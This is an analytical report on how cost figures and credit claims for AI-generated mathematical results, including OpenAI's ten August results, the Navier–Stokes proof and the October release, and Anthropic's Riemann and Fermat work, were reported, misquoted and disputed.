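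A very fast team could have finished a formalization within days, so one could already have existed when Particle News published its summary. But the documents OpenAI released show no sign of one, and neither Particle News nor Muliarchuk names whoever did the check. The claim may have started as a misreading, perhaps of a sentence like the one in which Latent Space mentions Lean only to say that this model is different. Lean proofs of the disproof have since been written, which makes the error harder to notice for anyone who looks it up today.

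Muliarchuk used the supposed Lean check to recommend having AI generate an answer and a formal system verify it. The unit distance disproof isn't an example of this, since a general-purpose model wrote an ordinary proof and mathematicians read it. The advice may still be good, and many of the systems that prove theorems in Lean do work that way.

### "Roughly $2,000" for ten results

The August figure comes from OpenAI, which wrote that the tokens would cost "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". The amount refers to the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". An internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model at the time, had found the solutions. API rates are the prices developers pay to use a model through their own software.

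The most natural reading of the sentence is $2,000 for all ten results, or $200 each on average. Slashdot's headline about solving decades-old problems for $2,000 fits this reading. Willison instead wrote that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 "on each one", which would allow a total of up to $20,000. He also changed "roughly" to "less than", and "would cost" to "spent".

OpenAI's wording favors the lower figure, because "total" and "these problems" both suggest the whole set. Leech and colleagues estimated $100 to $1,000 per result for the October papers, which also fits $200 better than $2,000. This is weak support, because the October papers dealt with other problems and the estimate is rough. OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity by adding "for all ten".

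In the same post, Willison mentioned that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens in a search for cryptographic weaknesses. That is 50 times $2,000 but only 5 times $20,000, so a comparison of the two companies' spending depends heavily on which reading is used.

The $2,000 covers only finding the solutions, though some readers have described it as the cost of "producing" the results. OpenAI explained that people later turned the arguments into manuscripts with the same model's help, and that the model then formalized each argument in Lean. If one person earning $400 a day spent five days on each manuscript, that alone would cost $20,000, ten times the cost of the tokens. The formalization could also have cost more than the search.

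Even as a figure for finding the solutions, the $2,000 leaves several things open, including the token price. OpenAI multiplied the tokens Astra used by the price of Sol, a different model. Astra's own prices turned out to be about twice as high, so the same tokens would cost a customer about $4,000.

The dollar figure also leaves the number of tokens, and therefore the amount of computation, unclear, because the price of a token depends on its type. If Astra only wrote text, $2,000 would pay for 67 million tokens at Sol's price of $30 per million. If it mostly reread its own notes from the cache, at $0.50 per million, the number could be far higher. With the mix in the earlier example of a $25 run, 20 cached tokens for every token written, $2,000 would pay for 920 million tokens.

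The word "needed" is ambiguous too. Suppose Astra solved a problem on its third attempt and each attempt cost $100. One could say the solution needed $100 of tokens, because the first two attempts contributed nothing, or $300, because nobody knew which attempt would succeed. OpenAI didn't say which way it counted.

The largest gap is the number of problems that Astra failed to solve. Brown confirmed that there were some, but OpenAI gave no number in August. It called the ten results "a selection", which suggests it had others. Counting the failures would raise the average cost per solved problem, while counting any unpublished successes would lower it.

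In a forum discussion, someone asked whether the $2,000 included attempts that led to nothing. Someone in the discussion guessed that the full cost was 10 to 100 times higher, which would be $20,000 to $200,000. That guess shouldn't be quoted as an estimate of what OpenAI spent.

The October release allows a rough check of the guess. OpenAI's model fully or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems in that release, or about one in 11. If the August problems had the same success rate and each failure cost as much as a success, the total would be about 11 times the success-only cost, or $22,000. If each failure cost five times as much, the total would be about 50 times the success-only cost, or $100,000. Both results fall within the guessed range. But OpenAI may have chosen the August problems differently, and a higher success rate would lower the multiple.

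If the full cost was at least ten times higher, each of the ten results cost $2,000 or more. Willison's "$2,000 on each one" would then be close to the true cost per solved problem, though he probably misread what OpenAI wrote.

### How figures change when people repeat them

The two figures changed in four ways:

- *Lost hedge*: a guess becomes a fact, or an upper limit becomes an estimate.
- *Changed unit*: a list-price cost becomes a company's "compute bill".
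- *Changed scope*: a total becomes a cost per problem, or the cost of finding a solution becomes the cost of the finished paper.
- *Added detail*: a new claim appears beside the number, such as a check in Lean or an inside source.

A lost hedge is the easiest error to fix, because checking the source one step back is usually enough. The newsletter's headline omitted the hedge, but the text below it included it. A changed scope tends to distort the number most. Confusing the cost of all ten results with the cost of each one changes the figure by a factor of ten, and leaving out failures could change it even more.

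Added details make people trust a figure more, even when the number stays the same. "Under $1,000, according to internal OpenAI communications" sounds much better supported than "speculated to be under $1,000". A false detail can also help a reader trace a figure, because two pages with the same mistake probably share a source.

Some of the changes made AI look more expensive. EPRINC's "roughly $1,000" is higher than most of the estimates behind it, and Willison's reading multiplied OpenAI's figure by ten. This suggests that many of the errors came from haste or unclear wording, not a wish to promote AI. A reader who assumes that every repeated figure is too low will therefore sometimes correct in the wrong direction, and has to look up the original sentence.

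## What companies disclosed about the cost of later results

In August OpenAI described the cost of ten results in one ambiguous sentence. From September it reported how many agents, hours and tokens one famous result took and, for several hundred other results, how many problems were attempted. Outsiders still couldn't see the logs, but they could check some of these figures against each other.

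### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On September 8, OpenAI published an internal model's proof that such a flow can break down. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in finite time.

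OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents" and that the solution came about 88 hours after the first launch. The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens on this problem and about 300 billion across all the problems they tried. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. The page contains no dollar figure.

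The cost "in the millions of dollars" comes from a press call, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* attributes it to OpenAI executives. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* repeats the figure and names Axios as its source. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* says only that running so many agents "is likely to have cost millions of dollars", which seems to be the newspaper's own inference. The executives' remark is the only company statement behind the figure, and "millions" could mean $2 million or $9 million.

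OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through, so the 880,000 agent-hours calculated earlier are an upper limit if 10,000 was the group's peak size. In that case, each million dollars of cost comes to at least $1.14 per agent-hour.

An outsider can learn very little from that number. The $1.14 can't be compared with the hourly rent of a chip, because one chip can serve many agents at once and an agent waiting for a program to finish uses almost no computation. If the executives had said "hundreds of millions", the result would have been at least $114 per agent-hour, and an outsider would have had no firm grounds for rejecting that either.

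The token count allows a better test. Dividing 130 billion tokens by 880,000 agent-hours gives about 148,000 tokens per agent-hour, or 41 per second. This is close to Rybin's typical model speed of 50 per second, so the three published figures are consistent. The test can't detect an error of a factor of two, because an average of only 5,000 agents would mean 82 tokens per second each, which is also possible. It can detect a misplaced decimal point, because 1.3 trillion tokens would have required 410 per second, which would suggest a mistake.

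Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, but noted that the internal model's cost structure is unknown. At that rate, $50 per million tokens, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI counted only output tokens, but the agents also read a great deal, including each other's messages. If reading raised the cost by the same proportion as in the earlier example of a $25 run, the total would be nearly $11 million.

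Binder instead estimated the number of arithmetic operations and arrived at a cost of $2.7 million. The table compares these estimates with a figure of more than $40 million from an unsigned web summary, *OpenAI Reports Navier-Stokes Singularity Discovery Using 10,000 AI Agents*.

| Cost of the Navier–Stokes search | Basis | Per agent-hour, at least | Per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
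| $2.7 million | Binder's estimate of operations | $3 | $21 |
| $6.5 million | Output tokens at Astra's price | $7 | $50 |
| $11 million | The same, with a guess for reading | $12 | $83 |
| $40 million | No stated basis | $45 | $308 |

The $40 million figure works out to $308 per million output tokens, which is six times Astra's price and well above the $180 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 Pro. It also works out to $45 per agent-hour, which doesn't look absurd. The internal model had no price, so the comparison with those prices doesn't strictly disprove the figure, but nothing OpenAI has published supports it.

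A second untraceable number is the cost of the Lean proof, which a commenter on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) put at $1 million or $2 million of compute without giving a source. At Astra's output price, that would buy 20 to 40 billion tokens. Writing them in 17 hours at the speed calculated above would have taken 8,000 to 16,000 agents working throughout. OpenAI could clearly run that many, but it hasn't said how many it used.

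OpenAI's total of 300 billion tokens is useful because it includes failed attempts. The company set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and it announced two solutions. The second was a related result about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found it in about 50 hours. At the same writing speed, those 5,000 agent-hours would produce 740 million tokens, which would cost about $37,000 at list price.

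OpenAI spent $15 million at list prices on a set of very hard problems and solved two of them, and one of the solutions was worth a Millennium Prize. The average of $7.5 million per solved problem is far too high for Euler and is little help in estimating the cost of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI didn't say how many problems were in the set, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate.

Even the 130 billion tokens probably include a lot of unsuccessful work. OpenAI gave groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, with some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others looking for a breakdown. People also redirected the groups and used Codex to pass the best ideas between them, and the published figures don't include the cost of that labor.

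### How many problems the October model solved

OpenAI said its model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems for the October release, so that release has a published denominator. News reports mostly attributed this figure to OpenAI, including TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

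The success rate is 9.3% if all 372 results, each a family of related manuscripts, count as successes. But Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of them, with special cases solved in another 27%. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, lowers the rate to 5.9%.

Both rates count each family as one problem, but a family could count as several. Family 102 in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a listing on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about the limits of approximate computation. The family also includes separate papers on how hard it is to approximate several well-known problems about networks. If each of the 722 manuscripts had solved a different problem on OpenAI's list, the rate would be 18%. The true rate is surely lower, since some papers only support others.

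By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs because of errors and repaired 14 others. Removing three of the 372 results would lower the rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%. More corrections may follow, since OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Two other success rates have circulated for OpenAI's work, and they differ widely. One comes from theHigherGeometer (2026), a post on a social network for mathematicians, which quoted a blog's rumor that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems" to get the ten August results. That would be a success rate of 2%, but the blog called the rumor "word on the math streets of SF", so the figure isn't a reliable measurement.

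The other rate is 45%, which Leech and colleagues attribute to an earlier OpenAI announcement. They probably mean the September statement that a model had solved more than 100 open problems. If 100 solutions were 45% of the problems tried, the model had tried about 220 by then. If the October totals include that first batch, the remaining 3,780 or so problems produced about 270 results, a rate of 7%.

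The success rate could fall from 45% to 7% without the model getting worse, because OpenAI may have started with the problems that looked most promising, or counted partial solutions differently. A success rate depends on which problems were attempted, so an outsider can't tell whether 9.3% is high or low without the list. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 as major open problems and call the 9.3% rate "insanely impressive".

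### What three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs

OpenAI said the average result took the "equivalent compute of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". ChatGPT Pro has a setting in which a model uses much more computation than usual on each answer. The comparison helps subscribers, who know roughly what three hours of Pro thinking can produce, but an hour of Pro thinking isn't a fixed amount of computation.

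The model behind the setting changes. OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, two weeks before the release, and didn't specify which version its statement referred to. The amount of computation in a Pro hour also depends on the speed of the chips and, if Rybin is right that Pro products run 5 to 100 copies of a model side by side, on the number of copies. To give an "equivalent" figure, OpenAI converted the internal model's computation into Pro hours, but it didn't explain how in the announcement.

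Leech and colleagues roughly convert three Pro hours into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, a range that reflects this uncertainty. One copy of a model writing 50 tokens per second would produce 540,000 tokens in three hours, so their token range corresponds to between 2 and 37 copies running in parallel. Their dollar range implies a price of $100 per million tokens at the low end and $50 at the high end, but at GPT-5.5 Pro's price of $180 per million, 20 million tokens would cost $3,600.

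These figures include only the cost of successful attempts. If the model tried each problem once and each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI paid for 10.75 attempts per result, which raises the cost per solved problem to about $1,100 to $10,800. The table shows how other assumptions change this range.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | $100 | $1,000 |
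| Failures included, at the same cost as successes | $1,100 | $10,800 |
| The same, counting only full solutions | $1,700 | $17,100 |
| Failures included, at five times the cost of successes | $5,000 | $49,800 |

If each attempt cost the same, all 4,000 would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. So trying thousands of open problems may have cost less than the Navier–Stokes search alone.

An average also hides differences between results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that "most results" averaged about three hours, but OpenAI's sentence gave the average over results, which doesn't show how long most of them took. Many could have taken half an hour each and a few could have taken days. In Binder's estimates, the solution that used the most computation used 50 times as much as the one that used the least. At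 the rate Binder's dollar figures imply, the costs range from about $7 to $330.

Formalizing a proof may cost more than finding it. Binder put the mean cost of formalization at $940 over 49 problems, more than eight times the $110 mean for solving. The ratio is rough because the two means come from different sets of problems. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether its three hours cover only the search for a proof. If they do, they could leave out most of the computation behind a result that comes with a Lean proof.

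At least one result, a proof about the Riemann zeta function, came from outside OpenAI's standard procedure, according to a statement by the company that Leech and colleagues reported. They inferred that the proof needed far more than three hours. In it, OpenAI's model showed that none of the function's zeros, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has a real part above 7/8.

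If three hours is the mean over all 372 results, the results took 1,116 Pro hours in total. The zeta result can't have taken more than that, which would cost about $37,000 to $372,000 at Leech and colleagues' rates. If it did take more, OpenAI must have left it out of the average, and the most expensive result in the release, perhaps also the most important, has no published cost.

### Anthropic's disclosures

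Anthropic has also published some figures about its models' research. In the summer of 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview used the $100,000 worth of tokens mentioned earlier to search for weaknesses in cryptography. Willison (2026), who reported the figure, quoted one of the prompts, in which someone told the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". This suggests that people rejected easy findings and sent the model back for harder ones.

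The $100,000 seems to have been the cost of the whole search, including dead ends. OpenAI's $2,000 excluded spending on problems that its model failed to solve, which could explain the whole fiftyfold gap. If OpenAI tried 500 problems in August, as rumored, and spent $200 on each, its total would also have been $100,000.

Neither company's figure supports a comparison of efficiency, because there is no common unit for the value of a weakness in a cryptographic system and a theorem about prime numbers. Willison's account is also unclear about whether Anthropic calculated the $100,000 at list prices or from its own costs.

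For another project, Anthropic published a token count instead of a dollar cost. A team of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reported that the agents, using an internal model "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1", took a little under two weeks and generated about six billion output tokens.

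The token count is more useful than either dollar figure because anyone can multiply it by the current price of Fable 5.1, and recalculate when the price changes. At $50 per million tokens, the price implied for Astra, the output would cost $300,000. The token count is also consistent with the reported time, since about 100 agents writing 50 tokens per second would produce six billion tokens in two weeks. As with Navier–Stokes, the cost of what the agents read is missing. Because Wiles had already supplied the main ideas, the figure measures the cost of formalizing a known proof and can't be used to estimate the cost of finding a new one.

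### The Riemann hypothesis and matrix multiplication

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes have real part 1/2. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the announcement that describe the mathematics and the collaboration but give no cost, token count or number of agents. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives no cost either.

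Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a blog post, complains about this omission. Its author had spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extra usage for a smaller mathematical project, and guessed that Alpöge's proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. Multiplying the two gives $1.3 million, which isn't a reliable estimate of the proof's cost because the author had no information about Alpöge's computing and subscriptions don't charge by the token.

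The size of the finished work gives a rough lower limit on its cost. According to the same post, it consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean and an unpublished draft of more than 250,000 pages. OpenAI's summary of the unit distance reasoning had about 890 tokens per page. At that density, the draft would contain about 220 million tokens. If a line of Lean averages 12 tokens, which is an assumption, the code adds another 210 million. Writing it all once, at $50 per million tokens, would cost around $20,000.

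The actual cost was almost certainly higher, because agents reread their work, discard drafts and try approaches that fail. To reach $1.3 million, Claude would have had to write about 60 tokens for every token in the finished text. That ratio is quite possible, but so is one of 10 or 500.

It is also unclear which work to count toward a result's cost. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made unexpected progress on a related problem during another attempt, raising the share of zeros proven to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Although that attempt missed its original goal, someone adding up the cost of the Riemann proof could reasonably include it as earlier work on the same subject or leave it out.

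The matrix multiplication result concerns how quickly the number of arithmetic steps has to grow with n when two n-by-n tables of numbers are multiplied. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists the faster method, which needs about n^2.25 steps, as family 107 of the October release. The listing has no separate cost for the method, but the published three-hour average presumably includes it if it came from the standard procedure. In November, OpenAI followed with a proof that no method can do better, and it doesn't appear to have published a cost for that proof.

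Binder also found that the companies were inconsistent about releasing data that could substitute for the missing costs. The Navier–Stokes page has a token count but doesn't list the number of problems. The October release does list the number of problems, but its headline usage figure is in Pro hours, so an outsider has to guess how many tokens a Pro hour contains to compare the two.

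## Claims about what the AI itself contributed

A token count shows how much a model wrote, but not whether the decisive idea came from the model, a person or an older paper. In four well-known cases between October 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI had to correct or defend its account of a model's work. All four cases involve the same company, so they can't show whether other companies describe their models' work more accurately.

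### October 2025: ten Erdős problems

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that it had made progress on 11 more and that all of them had been open for decades.

GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the ten problems. On Bloom's website, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution, and he didn't know of these. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Bloom's reply, which called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation".

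Earlier posts by OpenAI's researchers had been accurate, according to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). On October 12, Sébastien Bubeck praised GPT-5 Pro as "superhuman at literature search" for locating a 20-year-old solution to problem 339. His colleague Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Weil changed "listed as open", which described the problems' status on a website, to "previously unsolved", which meant that nobody had solved them. The Decoder called the phrase "found solutions" ambiguous, and it is, since it can mean looking solutions up or working them out.

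Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI employees who had spread it apologized. The Decoder misquoted Bloom's correction, changing "misrepresentation" to "misinterpretation", which sounds more like an honest misunderstanding.

Bloom considered the literature search useful and impressive in its own right. Seven months later, OpenAI published remarks by him and other mathematicians with the unit distance disproof. Shein (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, took this as a sign that the company had learned its lesson. Readers therefore had a prominent critic's assessment on the day of the announcement.

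### February 2026: First Proof

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that its authors had already solved and offered as a test for AI. OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at all ten on February 14. Six days later, OpenAI estimated that at least five of the proofs, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. It said the model had run "with limited human supervision".

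According to OpenAI's own description, the people supervising the model sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. They also asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented on them, and they arranged an exchange between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.

A strict rule that people may contribute no mathematical ideas would allow the formatting, but the other kinds of help are harder to classify. When a person suggested a retry, the strategy may have been the model's own, but the person had judged it worth pursuing, and such judgments are much of the skill in research. OpenAI said the clarifications were meant to make the reasoning easier to verify. But a request to clarify a step also shows the model where an expert had doubts, and the model might repair a gap while rewriting that step.

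For some problems, people also chose the best of a few attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a person always recognizes a correct proof. With three attempts, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The model's apparent success rate more than doubles, although the model is no better and a person had to pick out the correct proof.

OpenAI reported that these things happened for "some attempts" and "some problems" but didn't say which, so readers can't tell how many of the five proofs the model produced alone. OpenAI added an appendix of prompts, but these "aim to simulate our manual interactions", so they are a reconstruction of what people typed.

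The model was also still in training, and people used several versions of it. James Lee, the OpenAI researcher who tried it on the problems, said it solved problems 9 and 10 first, problem 6 later and problem 4 two days after that. The later successes could be due to further training, more attempts or the suggested retries.

OpenAI initially believed that its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official First Proof commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It also admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". Outsiders could find the error in problem 2 because the proof was public, but they would have had no way to find an error in the description of the supervision.

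### August 2026: Astra's ten results

When OpenAI announced the ten results with the $2,000 token bill, it wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" and credited its system with the mathematical arguments themselves.

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that experts soon traced two of the most exciting results to recent papers. One result improves the limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that OpenAI's paper presented as its own but that came from a 2016 paper by Yeshiva University mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator.

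The other result concerns groups, which are sets of objects that combine according to certain rules. A group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way, and Astra's proof showed that at least one group isn't sofic. The key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

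Miller accused OpenAI of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and said that this "points to research misconduct". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the paper to credit the earlier ideas, but blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the exaggeration in the announcement.

A spokesperson replied that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The company planned small updates to the paper that week. It also changed the announcement, and Scientific American quoted the new version as calling each problem a "long-standing open problem".

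The original sentence was misleading because most readers would have concluded that mathematicians had been stuck for ten years, and the 2016 and 2019 papers show that they hadn't been. OpenAI could have defended it by pointing to the words "on the main result", since a paper can supply a crucial tool without improving the main result itself.

There is much less evidence that anyone left out Miller's paper deliberately. Scientific American cites no document or witness showing that people at OpenAI knew of it, and an inadequate literature search would have led to the same omission. The spokesperson's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because it mostly addressed correctness rather than the charge about credit.

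A similar problem had come up in May. Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that the unit distance proof contained ideas very similar to earlier work that it didn't credit. She said this would be "professional malpractice" for a human who knew that work. It is hard to say whether a model "knew" a paper in this sense, because the paper may have been among billions of pages of training data, and the model may have used its ideas without being able to identify their source.

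### September 2026: the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI presented the Navier–Stokes proof as the work of an internal AI system. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had published related results with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, along with a statement about OpenAI's conduct. The two had collaborated privately on the subject for about a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

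The dates come from OpenAI, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge prove that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force |
| August 22 | They have a version of the proof verified in Lean |
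| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumors that two Millennium problems have been solved and launches its agents |
| September 5 | The agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem |
| September 6 | Buckmaster and OpenAI speak by phone |
| September 7 | Buckmaster publishes the pair's results and his statement, two minutes before midnight |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof |

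#### What OpenAI had heard

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI, after learning about his work with Alpöge, concentrated on the pair's method. The method, called forcing, applies an outside force to the fluid to make the equations break down. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumor that turned out to be about the pair prompted its effort. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication.

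A rumor can reveal that a solution exists without revealing how it works. In eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of public posts about the dispute, Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI tries to trace the rumor. He was told that the original version had Claude proving both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, to be *true*. For Navier–Stokes, this would mean that flows always stay smooth, the opposite of what OpenAI's agents found. Anyone who had heard only that version would have learned nothing about forcing. People at OpenAI may have heard other versions, though, and one economist in the collection wrote that the company had followed a path based partly on rumors of a strategy.

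The agents could also have reached the method from public sources. The official problem includes the force, although most experts leave it out, and OpenAI says it gave all versions to separate groups of agents. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing the use of forcing, and Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), OpenAI's paper cites this work. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the two mathematicians' work.

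A similarity between the two teams' proofs is therefore weak evidence that one drew on the other. It is still some evidence, because forcing was an unusual approach, and two teams are less likely to choose an unusual approach independently than a standard one.

People also disagreed about how similar the proofs were. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covered a press briefing where Bubeck said that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, but that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way. Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof looked more like another Euler proof, which he and Buckmaster hadn't published. If a careful comparison confirmed this, it would be more troubling than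 a resemblance to their published work, although both proofs could still have come from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas.

#### Whether private sessions entered the training data

Buckmaster had put drafts from the whole project into Codex. He wrote that OpenAI told him its model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked about training. He added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

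OpenAI stated in its announcement that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It conceded that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products (data with names and other personal details removed) might have "helped improve our models", though it considered this unlikely. Both statements can be true, because a model can learn from a session during training without any researcher or agent opening it.

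A day later, OpenAI gave the New York Times a stronger denial, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes. The company called it "impossible" that anything Buckmaster typed into Codex during "the last two months" had affected the system, even through training. That period includes the breakthrough of August 15 but not most of the year that the pair had worked together, and the statement doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts, so it doesn't contradict the earlier hedge. If the statement is accurate, and so far it rests on the company's word, Buckmaster's own sessions from the time of the breakthrough can't have helped OpenAI's model.

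Buckmaster also drew an unsupported conclusion from OpenAI's statement that it had been training the model since August 28. He took this as an admission that the training data came from after his discovery, but the date shows only when the training took place, and the data could have been much older.

Thom, whose 2019 paper the result on non-sofic groups built on, raised the same question about his own work. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Verge, says he and his colleagues had discussed mathematics with ChatGPT before the August announcement. He was struck by how well OpenAI knew methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising route to a solution. When he asked the company whether it had trained on his chats, it addressed only direct access in its answer. Notebookcheck's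 *"Plainly dishonest": mathematician says OpenAI lied to him* reported that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

Thom's suspicion has an innocent explanation, since a model could have learned much of his approach from his published papers. But he is right that a chat still contains the mathematical idea after a name is removed from it.

#### How much people guided the agents

In its first report, Scientific American cited Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI's model had finished the job "with a single prompt". OpenAI's account describes much more guidance. After the agents solved the Euler problem, people judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and gave the agents the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, and switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The group that found the proof had also received prompts with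 the best insights from other groups.

These later prompts drew on the agents' own results, so people seem to have supplied more direction than mathematics. Smithsonian Magazine wrote that the agents worked "largely autonomously", which is fair for a single agent but less so for the search as a whole. According to the European Mathematical Society, OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together.

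#### How the dispute stands

OpenAI has recognized the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and says it doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize. Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck wanted to keep Alpöge off a joint paper because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory". This dispute over which people deserve credit has no bearing on what the AI did. The published evidence doesn't show whether the pair's data contributed to OpenAI's proof.

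### Records that would answer these questions

The four cases involve different questions about an AI's contribution, and each requires its own records.

| Question | Records that would help answer it | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI find an existing solution or discover a new one? | Earlier papers and their dates, and a log of the AI's searches | Anyone can read the papers, but the company has the log |
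| Did the AI work alone or with guidance? | Every prompt in order, and the attempts that people rejected | The company |
| Is the argument new or assembled from earlier ideas? | The full proof and the earlier literature | Anyone with the expertise to compare them |
| Was the work independent of other people's unpublished work? | Training data, access logs, and messages about rumors | Mostly the company, while the other researchers have their own drafts and chats |

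Whether a result is new and whether the AI produced it alone are separate questions. A proof can be new even though a person suggested the strategy, and an AI working entirely alone can reproduce an argument from 1980.

#### Finding or discovering

Bloom could correct Weil quickly because the papers GPT-5 found were public. Showing that no earlier solution existed is harder, because someone may have published one in an obscure journal or under different terminology. Even if the log shows no searches, the model may have reproduced a proof it memorized in training. Memorization is very unlikely if the only earlier solution appeared after the company collected its training data and the model had no internet access.

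#### Alone or guided

The number of prompts is a poor measure of how much people guided a model, because one message containing the key idea may add most of the mathematics, far more than fifty messages telling the model to continue. Readers therefore need the text of the prompts, including any generated with another AI tool. With a log for each First Proof problem, readers could have seen whether the model produced the proof before or after experts commented.

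#### New or assembled

Experts can judge originality from the published proof alone, but they may disagree. Arul Shankar, another mathematician who reviewed the unit distance proof, wrote that it showed AI models can have "original ingenious ideas", as Shein reported. Wood found similar ideas in the literature. Both can be right, because a combination can be original even if its parts are not, and most human mathematics also builds on earlier methods. Listing which steps came from which papers is more informative than calling a proof "new". Such a list would also have given Miller the credit he lacked.

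#### Independent or informed

Information from other people can help to different degrees. Knowing that a solution exists helps least, but it makes spending millions of dollars looking for one more sensible. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumor of an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. Knowing the general method helps more because it rules out most of the possible approaches, and having a draft helps most. OpenAI has acknowledged only knowing that a solution existed. Its internal messages from around September 1 could show whether anyone there had also heard about the method.

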